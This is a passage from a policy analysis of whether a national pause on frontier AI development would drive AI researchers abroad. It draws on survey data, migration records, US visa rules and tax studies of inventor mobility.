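A legal pause would remove several of these obstacles. Nobody would have to defy a manager to stop work, because the lab would have to stop too, and rivals in the same country would stop on the same day. But the pause would not bind rivals in other countries.

Visa status discourages foreign researchers from stopping work under the pledge, but under a national pause it would start to push some of them abroad. A lab that laid off its visa holders would start their 60-day clock, even though they had complied with the pause. Some would have to leave the country even if they supported the pause, and the most attractive offers might come from labs still allowed to do the work they know best. A government could prevent much of this by letting them stay without a sponsor for as long as the pause lasts.

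### When weapons scientists lost their work

Researchers have directly asked one group of scientists, those in Russia, about taking dangerous knowledge abroad. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments feared that weapons experts would sell their skills to hostile states, so they funded grants to keep the experts in civilian work at home.

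Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. Of these, 21 per cent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields (*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004). *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) gives the figure as one-fifth. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to consider it, and experience of weapons research made no difference.

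Half of the respondents had received Western grants. Of these, 12 per cent would consider a move, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. (These figures imply an average of 18 or 19 per cent, slightly below the reported 21.) Ball concluded that "the programs work". They may well have worked, but Ball and Gerber didn't assign the grants at random. Scientists with friends in Western universities may have been both more likely to win grants and less willing to move to North Korea.

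The survey missed the people who worried Western governments most, the nuclear weapons scientists at the institutes of Russia's atomic energy ministry, because the ministry refused the researchers access. It was also easy for respondents to say they "would consider" it, as it was for the AI researchers in 2019.

Most American AI researchers are well paid, have savings and could find other work at home during a pause, whereas many of the Russians had watched their salaries collapse. On that comparison, fewer than a fifth of the Americans would consider working for a hostile state. But they could also move to Britain or Canada, where they could live comfortably without being accused of treachery, and the Russian figure is a poor guide to how many would do that.

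The grants are probably the most relevant part. If steady pay and interesting work at home halved the number of Russians who were tempted, then what a government offers researchers during a pause could matter as much as what it forbids. A well-funded programme of safety research might keep many people who would otherwise listen to foreign recruiters, and it would be cheap compared with what the labs now spend. A majority of Ball and Gerber's respondents also approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad.

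### A question that would settle more of it

A better survey would describe a specific pause and ask people what they would do. It might tell staff at frontier labs that the United States will ban training runs above a stated threshold from next month, with no end date, and that their employer will keep them on at the same pay to do permitted work. Respondents would then divide 100 per cent among these outcomes for the following year:

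- staying in the country and doing permitted AI work
- staying and leaving AI for another field
- staying and working remotely for a lab abroad
- moving abroad and resuming the halted work
- moving abroad for some other job

To separate the effects of shared and unilateral pauses, the pollsters would randomly assign people to different versions of the question. In one, the United States pauses alone. In another, its allies join, and in a third, China joins as well. A fourth group would hear nothing about a pause, because many researchers expect to move anyway, as the 2019 answers show. Comparing the other groups with this one would show how much a pause changes the share of researchers who expect to move, which is the figure needed for the debate.

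Each version of such a survey would need about 200 respondents to distinguish reliably between 10 per cent moving abroad and 20 per cent, by the usual statistical conventions (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). Four versions would need about 800 respondents, which means inviting about 4,700 people at the 2019 response rate of 17 per cent. This is feasible if the labs cooperate, or at least don't object.

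Honest answers would be harder to get. Few people will tell a stranger that they plan to commit a crime, and working remotely for a foreign lab could be one. Pollsters can partly get around this by asking respondents what they expect their colleagues to do. They could also check a year later how many of the people who said they would move had done so, which would show how much to discount the other answers.

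Surveys could also usefully ask respondents whether they would move abroad if their team leader and closest colleagues were moving, since a foreign lab would gain more from a complete team than from the same number of researchers who had never worked together.

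## Records of where AI researchers have actually moved

Records of past moves help check what researchers tell pollsters. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so analysts reconstruct their careers from public information, and the results depend a good deal on which sources they use.

### How analysts count a move

One way to track moves is to compare the affiliations that researchers list on their papers and patents over time. If a researcher's papers give a Pittsburgh address until 2022 and a Beijing one from 2023, she has presumably moved. This method works for every country and goes back decades, but papers come out months after the work, and software that sorts authors by name can mistake two people with the same name for one person.

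Online career profiles also cover people who never publish. But they are current only if their owners update them, and people choose how to describe themselves. They cover China poorly because few people there use LinkedIn.

Other analysts draw a random sample of papers from a selective conference and look up each author's degrees and jobs by hand. This produces the most trustworthy career histories, but the samples are small and leave out anyone who didn't have a paper accepted that year.

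All of these methods work worst for the people a pause would affect most. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, companies produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training data for several of their largest models. An engineer who has spent three years running model training at such a company may not have written a paper since graduate school. If she has an online profile, it might not show whether she trains frontier models or maintains the billing system, because OpenAI and Anthropic call most of their technical employees "member of technical staff".

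### The fall in moves to the United States

Stanford HAI also reports in the AI Index that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year.

Both percentages almost certainly describe net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, although the wording suggests a count of arrivals. The chapter measures mobility as net flow, and the web edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), shows both percentages beside the net-flow chart. Net flow can fall sharply while arrivals fall only moderately. For example, if 430 researchers a month arrive and 300 leave, the net gain is 130. If 316 arrive and 290 leave a year later, the net gain is 26, a fall of 80 per cent, although arrivals have fallen by only 27 per cent.

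The arrivals and departures in that example are invented, but the net gains are close to the real ones. The United States' net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. An 80 per cent fall from 2024 to 2025 implies a 2024 figure of about 130. These appear to be monthly averages, because the figures for all the countries are whole numbers divided by twelve. If so, the United States gained about 312 researchers in 2025, and the same dataset lists 220,520 living there.

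Stanford HAI also reports that arrivals and departures are both declining. If so, arrivals in the United States must have dropped by at least 104 a month between 2024 and 2025, because a fall in departures alone would have raised the net flow. The percentage decline depends on how many people were arriving in 2024.

Delays in recording moves probably exaggerate the last year's drop. The figures come from Zeki, a company that tracks 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki assumes that people with no recent entry in their career history still live in their last known location. Someone who moved from Bangalore to Seattle in October 2025 but hasn't updated their profile still counts as living in Bangalore. Zeki averages its figures over twelve months to smooth out such delays, but the average still omits unrecorded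 moves.

If a third of the 2025 moves were missing in both directions, the true net flow would be 39 a month and the fall would be 70 per cent. Missing moves could explain the whole fall only if four-fifths of them were missing, which is hard to believe. The net flow also fell by about 60 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and most people have had time to update their profiles for those years. So the decline is real, but 80 per cent is probably too high for the last year. Tighter visa rules are among the likely causes of the decline.

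Boston Consulting Group tracks more than 220 million highly skilled people. Its report *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) found that cross-border moves by AI specialists fell by 12 per cent in 2025. An earlier edition, *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025), used data to August 2025 and found that the United States' share of AI movers had risen by 2.4 percentage points.

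These findings conflict with Zeki's less than they seem to. A country can take a larger share of the world's movers while the number of movers falls, and a share of arrivals doesn't count departures. BCG also counts a much broader group, since anyone with a bachelor's degree and one listed AI skill qualifies. The skills include data science and Apache Hadoop, a tool for processing large datasets that has little to do with frontier AI. By that definition, 315,000 AI specialists moved in 2025, nearly half as many people as Zeki tracks in total.

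The gain in America's share may not have been real either. In the later edition, AI is the only category of talent in which the United States did not widen its lead. The earlier edition reported a 528 per cent jump in AI movers, which BCG attributed to a large rise in the number of AI experts as people added AI to their skills. That edition's figures imply about 33,000 AI movers in 2024, while the later edition's imply about 358,000 for the same year. BCG changed its method between the two and warns that this makes them hard to compare.

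The group Zeki tracks is more relevant to a pause than BCG's, because its members have produced at least some AI research. BCG's closest equivalent is people with doctorates in any field, whose moves fell by 19 per cent, the steepest drop of any group it tracks. Both sources suggest that researchers had become less mobile by 2025, which is a reason to be careful about forecasts based on the freer movement of the 2010s.

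### Where America's researchers come from, and how many stay

The best data on researchers' origins come from MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that has since closed. Its staff sampled authors at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022, the conference whose authors Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. MacroPolo defined origin as the country where a person earned their first degree, so someone born in Shanghai who went to college in Michigan counts as American.

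*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 31 per cent of authors working at American institutions in 2019 came from the United States, 27 per cent from China, and 11 per cent each from Europe and India. By 2022, the combined American and Chinese share had risen from 58 to 75 per cent, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that the American share grew by about six points, which implies that about 38 per cent came from China in 2022.

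The wider sample changed a good deal in those three years:

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at a US institution | 59% | 42% |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

China was training many more researchers by 2022, and most of the additional ones were working there. As a result, the proportion of Chinese-trained authors who worked at American institutions fell from 56 per cent in 2019 to about a third in 2022. The figures don't suggest an exodus from America to China, because Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions made up about 16 per cent of all sampled authors in both years (27 per cent of the 59 per cent at American institutions in 2019, and 38 per cent of the 42 per cent in 2022). Their number probably grew, since the conference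 accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022.

The trend seems to have continued. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers by almost 4,000 authors. Half of these authors began their careers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

Conference samples of this kind compare different people in different years, so they can't show whether individuals leave. Sheehan and Zhuang at the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, took the 100 Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions from MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors and looked them up again in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were somewhere else.

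Those six years included a pandemic, visa delays, prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often failed, and rapidly improving job opportunities in China. Even so, about 2 per cent of the group left American institutions each year. *Voices of Innovation*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly found that 87 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad were still at American institutions in September 2022.

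The 2019 survey's forecasts implied that at least 16 per cent of researchers would leave within three years, but only 13 per cent of the Carnegie group had left American institutions after six. Unlike the Carnegie group, the survey covered researchers of every origin, but the comparison still supports giving less weight to what people say about moving.

The Carnegie figures come from a sample of only 100, so the true share going to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified employers by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab would count as working for an American institution. Some of the 87 may therefore already live outside the United States. During a pause, those researchers could be the easiest to keep on work halted in the United States, unless the law also covered American companies' foreign offices.

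### DeepSeek and the researchers who went back

DeepSeek is the Chinese lab whose R1 model unsettled American investors in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution study, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the affiliations of people named on the lab's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had some American affiliation, and for 31 of those it lasted just one year.

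An update from the Hoover Institution (2026), covering seven papers and 356 authors, had a similar result. Of those with known affiliations, 53.5 per cent had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

These percentages are rough. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 30 people from data annotation and 17 from business and compliance, about a quarter of all the names, and few of them are likely to have studied abroad. The core group of 31 people who appeared on all five early papers was a little more international. Half of the 28 with known affiliations had spent part of their careers outside China.

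The underlying database also appears to mix up the records of some authors and their namesakes. The American affiliations that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas, Pfizer and a fuel-cell company. These look more like the employers of other people with the same names, although some AI researchers do work in hospitals. Such errors would usually add foreign affiliations, so the share of authors who never left China may be higher than the study found.

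Zegart and Johnston also conclude that America trains researchers and then fails to keep them, because most of the authors with American experience ended up in China. Their data can't show this. Anyone who appears on a DeepSeek paper has, almost by definition, worked with a company in China, and people who studied in America and took a job at Google were unlikely to be in the sample. Carnegie started with people in America and followed them forward, so its figure of ten in a hundred is much better evidence of how many leave.

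The DeepSeek study shows that a strong lab can staff itself mostly with people who never worked in America. A pause in the United States would not affect that supply, and even a perfect ban on emigration wouldn't cut it off.

The researchers who go back can have an influence out of proportion to their number. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in the Carnegie sample, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest with freely available weights. Another of the ten founded a start-up, two lead work at large technology companies, and five are professors at leading universities.

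Yao Shunyu moved directly from the American frontier lab OpenAI to the internet company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. KrASIA also quotes a doctoral student in Texas who guessed that 30 per cent of the AI researchers he knew went back to China. That is three times Carnegie's figure, though a student's friends are younger than the Carnegie group and may face a harder job market. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that this is no longer true.

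### From ordinary moves to moves after a ban

Chinese-trained researchers are the largest group in America who could easily move to another country. They would need no visa for China if they kept their citizenship, they speak the language, and many have former classmates running labs. They would also find frontier work there. Stanford HAI reports that Chinese institutions produced 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from America, five from South Korea and one each from Britain, France and Canada. The British figure probably understates what London offers, since Google DeepMind is based there. Researchers who return to China might find it hard to leave again, because the country limits foreign travel by some AI staff.

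The other groups have less to go back to. Indian researchers could return without a visa, and more now stay at home. According to MacroPolo, about a fifth of top-tier Indian researchers did so in 2022, compared with almost none in 2019. But few Indian labs train models near the frontier. Europeans could find such work in London or Paris, though on a smaller scale than in California. Americans, the other large group, would need immigration approval to work abroad unless they held another country's passport.

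So the easiest move for many researchers would be to the country that advocates of a pause worry about most.

Headcounts are a poor guide to what a rival would gain, because a few organisations and people do much of the work. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 18 core contributors among its 194 authors. If 18 people like these left a halted American lab together and found enough chips, they could help a rival more than hundreds of arrivals with an AI skill on their profiles. Their move would not stand out in BCG's data, or even in Zeki's much smaller dataset, where a monthly flow of 18 people is within ordinary variation.

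The low departure rates of the past few years might not hold during a pause. Most of the 87 researchers who stayed did so while America offered the best-paid frontier work in the world and the most chips. A ban on that work would remove a main reason for staying. We can't tell from the records how many people would stay for family and other ties alone, because in ordinary times the work also gives them a reason to stay.

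These records provide a baseline for the worked example, in which one in ten frontier staff resume their work abroad within a year. Even if everyone who left went back to frontier work, departures would have to run at more than four times the Carnegie group's rate. That is a large increase, though perhaps not an absurd one for people whose jobs have just become illegal. But people ordinarily move one at a time, into posts that already exist. After a ban, thousands would be looking for work at once, and foreign labs short of chips couldn't employ them all. If a lab moved a whole team abroad, its members wouldn't have to compete for those jobs, but past migration data tell us almost nothing about how often that would happen.

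At the Carnegie group's rate, between 3% and 4% of Chinese-trained researchers would move to China over two years even without a pause, so those moves wouldn't count as leakage.

A pause would also very likely turn America's net flow of AI researchers negative. The net gain in 2025 was only 312 people, so 313 more departures or fewer arrivals would be enough. That is about one in 700 of the researchers Zeki counts in the country. Newspapers would correctly report that America was losing AI talent, but the figure would include people whose visas had run out and people who had gone home to teach. A government that wanted to know how much halted work had resumed abroad would do better to copy Carnegie's method by listing the staff of the halted projects on the first day of the pause and checking every few months where each of them works.

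## How visa rules decide who can leave and where they can go

A foreign researcher who lost her job because of a pause would have to satisfy the pausing state's rules to stay, and another country's rules to work there. Timing also matters, since someone who must leave within two months can't wait three months for a visa.

The United States has a lot of foreign researchers to lose, though many of those who trained abroad will have become citizens or permanent residents and no longer depend on a temporary visa.

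### Sixty days after a dismissal in the United States

The usual visa for a foreign engineer at an American lab is the employer-sponsored H-1B. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more, and Congress caps most new ones at 65,000 a year, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Another 20,000 are for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Universities and some research institutes are exempt from the cap.

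Suppose a lab dismisses an engineer on the first day of a pause. She was born in India, has an H-1B and has spent four years waiting for a green card, which gives permanent residence. The lab must notify the government that her job has ended and offer to pay her fare home. She can then stay for up to 60 days but can't work. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission, explains that the period ends sooner if her permission to stay runs out first, and that officials may shorten or refuse it. They rarely did so until recently, but refusals are becoming more common, according to *United States* (2026), a notice from the immigration law firm Fragomen.

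Her best chance is to find another employer who will file an H-1B petition within the 60 days. She could start work as soon as the new employer files it, and she wouldn't have to enter the visa lottery again. An engineer from a frontier lab would normally have little trouble finding one, but during a pause the labs most likely to want her would be dismissing people too. Banks, chip designers and firms that build products on existing models could still hire her.

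An O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no annual cap. It suits researchers with prizes, influential papers or very high pay. But an employer or agent has to file the petition, and the evidence and reference letters can take weeks to collect. If she already had an O-1 at the lab, she would face the same 60-day limit.

Her four years in the green-card queue would be of limited help. The United States issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7 per cent of them. Many Indians wait more than a decade. If the government has approved her old employer's petition, she generally keeps her place in the queue, but that does not give her the right to wait in the United States. Once she nears the front, she can file a final application. Manifest Law (2026), another immigration firm, points out that she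 may be able to stay without a work visa while that application is pending. Some people with approved petitions can also get a temporary work permit if they show "compelling circumstances".

She could instead apply for visitor or student status, or for dependant status if her husband has his own work visa. None of these would normally let her start a job straight away. Vic Goel, an immigration lawyer, told SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, that people who try to change status this way now face more obstacles. If she has found nothing by day 60, she has to leave, along with any family members whose status depends on hers.

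Junior researchers often have no H-1B. After an American degree, they can work for one year, or three in scientific fields, under a scheme called Optional Practical Training. They can be unemployed for a total of 90 days during that time, or 150 if they have the three-year permission. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, warns that under the rules in force since September, a student who overstays by 180 days can't re-enter the United States for three years.

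The 60-day period may also disappear. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing it for H-1B, O-1 and several other work visas. According to Fragomen, the engineer would then have to leave immediately unless she had other permission to stay. The public comment period closed on 10 November. Manifest Law's Jeff Joseph says such rules typically take more than a year to finish, so the change could be in force before any pause begins.

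The proposal doesn't settle when a job ends for someone on severance pay or garden leave, according to Manifest Law. If paid leave counts as employment, a lab could protect its foreign staff during a pause by keeping them on the payroll. It could also move them to work the pause permits, but would have to file a new petition if their duties changed substantially.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the halted labs employ 10,000 technical staff, 30 per cent of them on temporary visas, and dismiss half of the visa holders and half of the rest. If four in five of the dismissed visa holders find a new sponsor in time, 300 people have to leave, which is 3 per cent of the staff. If only half find one, perhaps because there is no longer a grace period, 750 have to leave. Many of them would take ordinary software jobs abroad, so these departures are not the same as leakage. But they would make it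 easier for foreign labs to hire people with frontier experience.

### The $100,000 fee

Someone who leaves the United States may find it expensive to come back. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for new H-1B visas, which had cost them $2,000 to $5,000. The order did not apply to renewals or to foreigners already in the country on student visas, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *DHS Proposes New $100K H-1B Fee Through Formal Rulemaking* explains that the order covered only workers who would have to collect their visas abroad.

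The dismissed engineer could therefore change employers within her 60 days without triggering the fee. If she went home and an American company wanted to hire her a year later, the company might have to pay it. Abolishing the grace period would leave more people in the second situation, because a worker generally has to be in valid status to switch employers without leaving the country.

For now, court orders prevent the government from collecting the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin of Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). The government appealed, but on 24 July the appeals court refused to let it collect the fee during the appeal. The judges thought the government was unlikely to win (Maurer, *Appeals Court Blocks $100,000 H-1B Fee for Now*, 2026). Trump has since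 extended his order imposing the fee to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).

Other judges have disagreed about the fee. One in Washington upheld it in December 2025, ruling that Congress had given the president broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners, according to National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026). The appeals court there heard arguments in March. In California, Judge Gilliam granted a partial injunction against the fee on 30 September, and the government appealed nine days later. All three appeals were still pending in late October, according to IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026).

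The government has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the annual cap, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). This one would cover people already in the United States, including new graduates of American universities. It probably wouldn't apply to the dismissed engineer, because she already has a place under the cap. The government expects the fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year, according to USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*, but that assumes employers would still fill all 85,000 places.

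No one seems to have published a measurement of how the 2025 fee affected AI hiring. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) cites a 92 per cent fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. Those firms depend on relatively cheap labour, and $100,000 could easily exceed what they earn from a new worker. The fee would probably deter a frontier lab less, since it pays a researcher several times as much, but a start-up or a university might be unable to afford it. Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was moving to increase operations in India, and linked this to wider changes in how the US government screens and processes visa applicants.

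### Where a dismissed researcher could go

Most rich countries want AI researchers, but they differ in whether an applicant needs a job first. The table lists some of the main visa routes at the end of 2025.

| Route | Who qualifies | Job offer needed | Usual time to a decision | Cap on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent | Leaders or promising researchers with an endorsement | No | Up to 8 weeks for the endorsement, then about 3 for the visa | None |
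| UK Skilled Worker | Graduate-level staff, usually paid at least £41,700 | Yes | About 3 weeks | None |
| Canada's Global Talent Stream | Specialists and people in listed technical jobs | Yes | About 2 weeks for the employer's approval, then 2 for the permit | None |
| EU Blue Card | Graduates and experienced IT staff above a national pay threshold | Yes | Up to 90 days | Member states may set one |
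| UAE golden visa | Scientists, skilled employees, investors and others | Depends on category | Varies | None |
| Singapore Employment Pass | Staff paid at least S$5,600 a month who pass a points test | Yes | About 10 working days | None |
| China's K visa | Young science and technology graduates | No | No fixed standard | None announced |

For someone with 60 days, visa routes that require a job offer can be quicker than those that don't. An engineer with an offer from a London lab could get a Skilled Worker visa in about three weeks. If she applied for a Global Talent visa on the day she was dismissed, she might still be waiting after eleven weeks. Singapore and Canada process visas fast enough if an employer there has already decided to hire her. Her old employer's foreign office could be the easiest place to get an offer, because the managers there already know her.

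If none of these comes through in time, she can always return to her country of citizenship. A Chinese researcher with a short deadline could therefore end up in Beijing even if she would rather work in London. She could apply for a British visa from there, but by then a Chinese lab might have hired her, and the Chinese government might not let her leave.

A receiving country can also create an immigration route specifically for workers in another country. In July 2023, Canada offered open work permits, which don't tie the holder to one employer, to people with American H-1B visas. Applicants took all 10,000 places within two days. This shows how much demand there was for a way out, but not how many people moved, because a permit was also useful as a backup in case the holder lost their job in the United States. In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government promised another fast route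 for H-1B holders. Canada's immigration plan for 2027 to 2029 keeps its overall targets and adds places for permanent residents, according to a Fragomen headline from November 2026.

The European Union admits more people than its slow procedure might suggest. Its members issued about 89,000 Blue Cards in 2023, more than three-quarters of them in Germany, but these covered every highly skilled profession. Denmark and Ireland don't take part, so the Blue Card offers no route to the American technology firms in Dublin. (Ireland has its own work permits.)

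In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates offers residence for up to ten years, and Saudi Arabia has had a special residence permit for exceptional talent since 2024. Singapore's most generous permit lasts five years and lets holders work for several employers. It is open to people who earn at least S$30,000 a month or have outstanding achievements. Many frontier researchers would meet the salary requirement.

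China's K visa, introduced on 1 October 2025, doesn't require an invitation from a Chinese employer. Holders can use it for scientific exchange, business and starting companies, but the rules are unclear on whether they can take an ordinary salaried job. The visa could be useful to Chinese-born researchers who became American citizens, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality and treats them as foreigners.

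### Moving the job when the worker can't move

A firm that can't bring a worker into the country can hire abroad instead. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studied this choice in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). She combined H-1B records with a government survey in which American multinationals must report how many people they employ in each foreign country.

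Glennon looked for changes in the supply of visas that had nothing to do with how well a particular firm was doing. A fast-growing company applies for more visas, so it gets more refusals, and it is probably expanding overseas anyway. Checking whether firms with more refusals also hired more people abroad wouldn't have shown whether the refusals caused the hiring.

The first was a cut in the annual H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000 for the 2004 fiscal year. Firms that had relied heavily on H-1B workers then expanded their foreign offices more than firms that hadn't, as we would expect if visa limits send jobs abroad. But the difference might have had other causes, since firms that use many H-1B workers tend to be in technology.

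Her second test deals with that problem better. In 2007 and 2008, employers took only days to file more petitions than the cap allowed, so the government held lotteries. Similar firms could end up with different numbers of workers purely by chance, and Glennon could compare what the luckier and less lucky firms did abroad.

On average, a firm hired about 0.4 people abroad for every visa it was refused. The most globalised multinationals hired about 0.9. Firms both expanded existing foreign offices and opened offices in new countries. The jobs went mainly to India and China, which had many skilled workers to hire, and to Canada, which was close by and let skilled foreigners in more easily. The effect was strongest at research-intensive firms whose work could be done remotely, which describes most AI labs.

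Refusing visas to foreign workers did not reliably keep jobs in the United States. A company might employ the same engineer at an office in Vancouver, or hire someone else in Bangalore.

The 0.4 is not an estimate of the leakage rate, though. The firms Glennon studied could still do the work legally in the United States, and for most refused visas they didn't add a job abroad. They might have hired an American or done without. During a pause, firms could not hire anyone in the United States for the halted work, so they would have a stronger reason to go abroad. But a team that trains frontier models is harder to move than a software team, because it needs thousands of chips, while a software team mainly needs an office and laptops. Glennon's figure also counts jobs rather than output, and a new team in Toronto may take a long time to match one that has worked together for years in San Francisco.

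### What a pausing state could change cheaply

If a country that paused AI development let foreign staff from halted projects stay until the pause ended, they would also need permission to take any legal job. A longer grace period wouldn't let them work, as Shen notes, and few families could live in San Francisco for a year without a salary. Congress could include both permissions in the law imposing the pause, so that they took effect when the pause did. The immigration agencies could make some of these changes by regulation, but the original 60-day rule took about a year from proposal to effect.

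Permanent residence would go further, because a green card would free researchers from depending on an employer. The government could limit the offer to people from a list of halted projects. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 is a small precedent. It let up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union apply for American residence without a job offer. A few thousand green cards for AI researchers would cost very little compared with what their employers spend on chips.

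The government would also have to avoid penalising labs that keep their foreign staff. Alongside the extension of the $100,000 fee, Trump signed an order calling for closer scrutiny of companies accused of laying off American employees while using H-1B visas, according to The New Indian Express. A lab that dismissed some Americans because of a pause and moved its visa holders to permitted work could attract that scrutiny, so it might dismiss the visa holders first to be safe.

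These measures would help only people who want to stay. In the invented example, they might prevent most of the 300 forced departures, but they would not affect an American citizen who wanted to join a lab in London. They could even make it less risky for a foreign researcher to try a job abroad, if her new status let her come back. Her old lab could still advertise the halted job at its London office and hire someone who had never lived in the United States.

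## What skilled people did when conditions at home worsened

Visa rules determine who can move, but the best available evidence on how many people will want to move comes from natural experiments, in which a change in tax, employment law or research funding makes a place less attractive to some skilled workers but not others. If the affected workers then leave at a higher rate than the rest, the change is the likely reason.

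None of these changes closely resembles a pause. A tax increase doesn't stop scientists from doing their work, and the chemists who fled Nazi Germany faced far worse threats than the end of a project.

### Star inventors and income tax

Taxes provide the most detailed evidence, because governments change them often and patents record where inventors live. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) followed inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000.

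Akcigit and colleagues compared inventors within the same country and year. Comparing countries that raised taxes with countries that didn't could mislead, because a government might raise taxes during a slump, when people would be leaving anyway. Most of the top 1 per cent of inventors, ranked by how often later patents cite theirs, earn enough to pay the top rate of tax. Inventors somewhat further down live in the same economy but are less likely to pay that rate. If only the top 1 per cent respond when the top rate changes, tax is probably the cause.

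When the share of each extra dollar that star inventors kept after tax rose by 1 per cent, the number of native stars in a country rose by about 0.03 per cent and the number of foreign stars by about 1 per cent. Economists call these figures elasticities.

Suppose a country has 1,000 native stars and 1,000 foreign ones, and raises its top tax rate from 40 to 50 per cent. The stars would then keep 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, or 17 per cent less. On these elasticities, the country would have about 995 native stars and 833 foreign ones. The 167 missing foreigners would include some who left and some who never came.

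The study's main patent records don't give nationality, so Akcigit and colleagues counted inventors as natives of the country where they first appeared in the records. Someone who moved from Delhi to Stanford as a student and filed her first patent in California counts as American. Many foreign-born researchers at American AI labs also arrived as students, so some of them would count as natives, the group that hardly responded to tax. But a cruder comparison, using patent applications that do record nationality, found a similar contrast, with elasticities of 0.07 for natives and 0.98 for foreigners.

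Foreign stars also responded when taxes fell. In 1986 the United States cut its top rate from 50 to 28 per cent, and Akcigit and colleagues compared how fast two groups of foreign inventors in the country grew:

| Foreign inventors in the United States | Growth per year before the cut | Growth per year after it |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| Top 10–25% | 12.7% | 11.3% |

In 1992, Denmark let foreign researchers pay a flat 30 per cent tax for three years instead of a top rate of about 60 per cent. Its share of foreign inventors rose, with an implied elasticity of 0.7. A country that wanted to attract researchers from a state that had paused AI development could copy this scheme quickly and cheaply.

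Even so, international moves were rare. Of the star inventors, 4.6 per cent changed country at any point in the records, which cover an average of 12 years for each inventor in the main sample. That is about 0.4 per cent a year, a fifth of the rate at which the Chinese-trained AI researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's data left American institutions.

Inventors at multinational companies were also more likely to take advantage of lower taxes abroad, but inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their company did a lot of its research there. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have foreign offices, which would make moving easier, but most American frontier researchers work close to their company's main research base, which would discourage them from moving. A pause would give them less reason to stay, because the halted research would no longer be going on there.

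These elasticities are most useful for estimating the effect of lower pay alone. If a pause moved frontier staff to permitted work at four-fifths of their former pay, the number of natives would fall by about 0.7 per cent and the number of foreigners by 20 per cent, partly through fewer arrivals. But someone who cares more about the halted work than the salary might leave even on full pay, and tax studies can't show how many people feel that way.

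### Moves between American states

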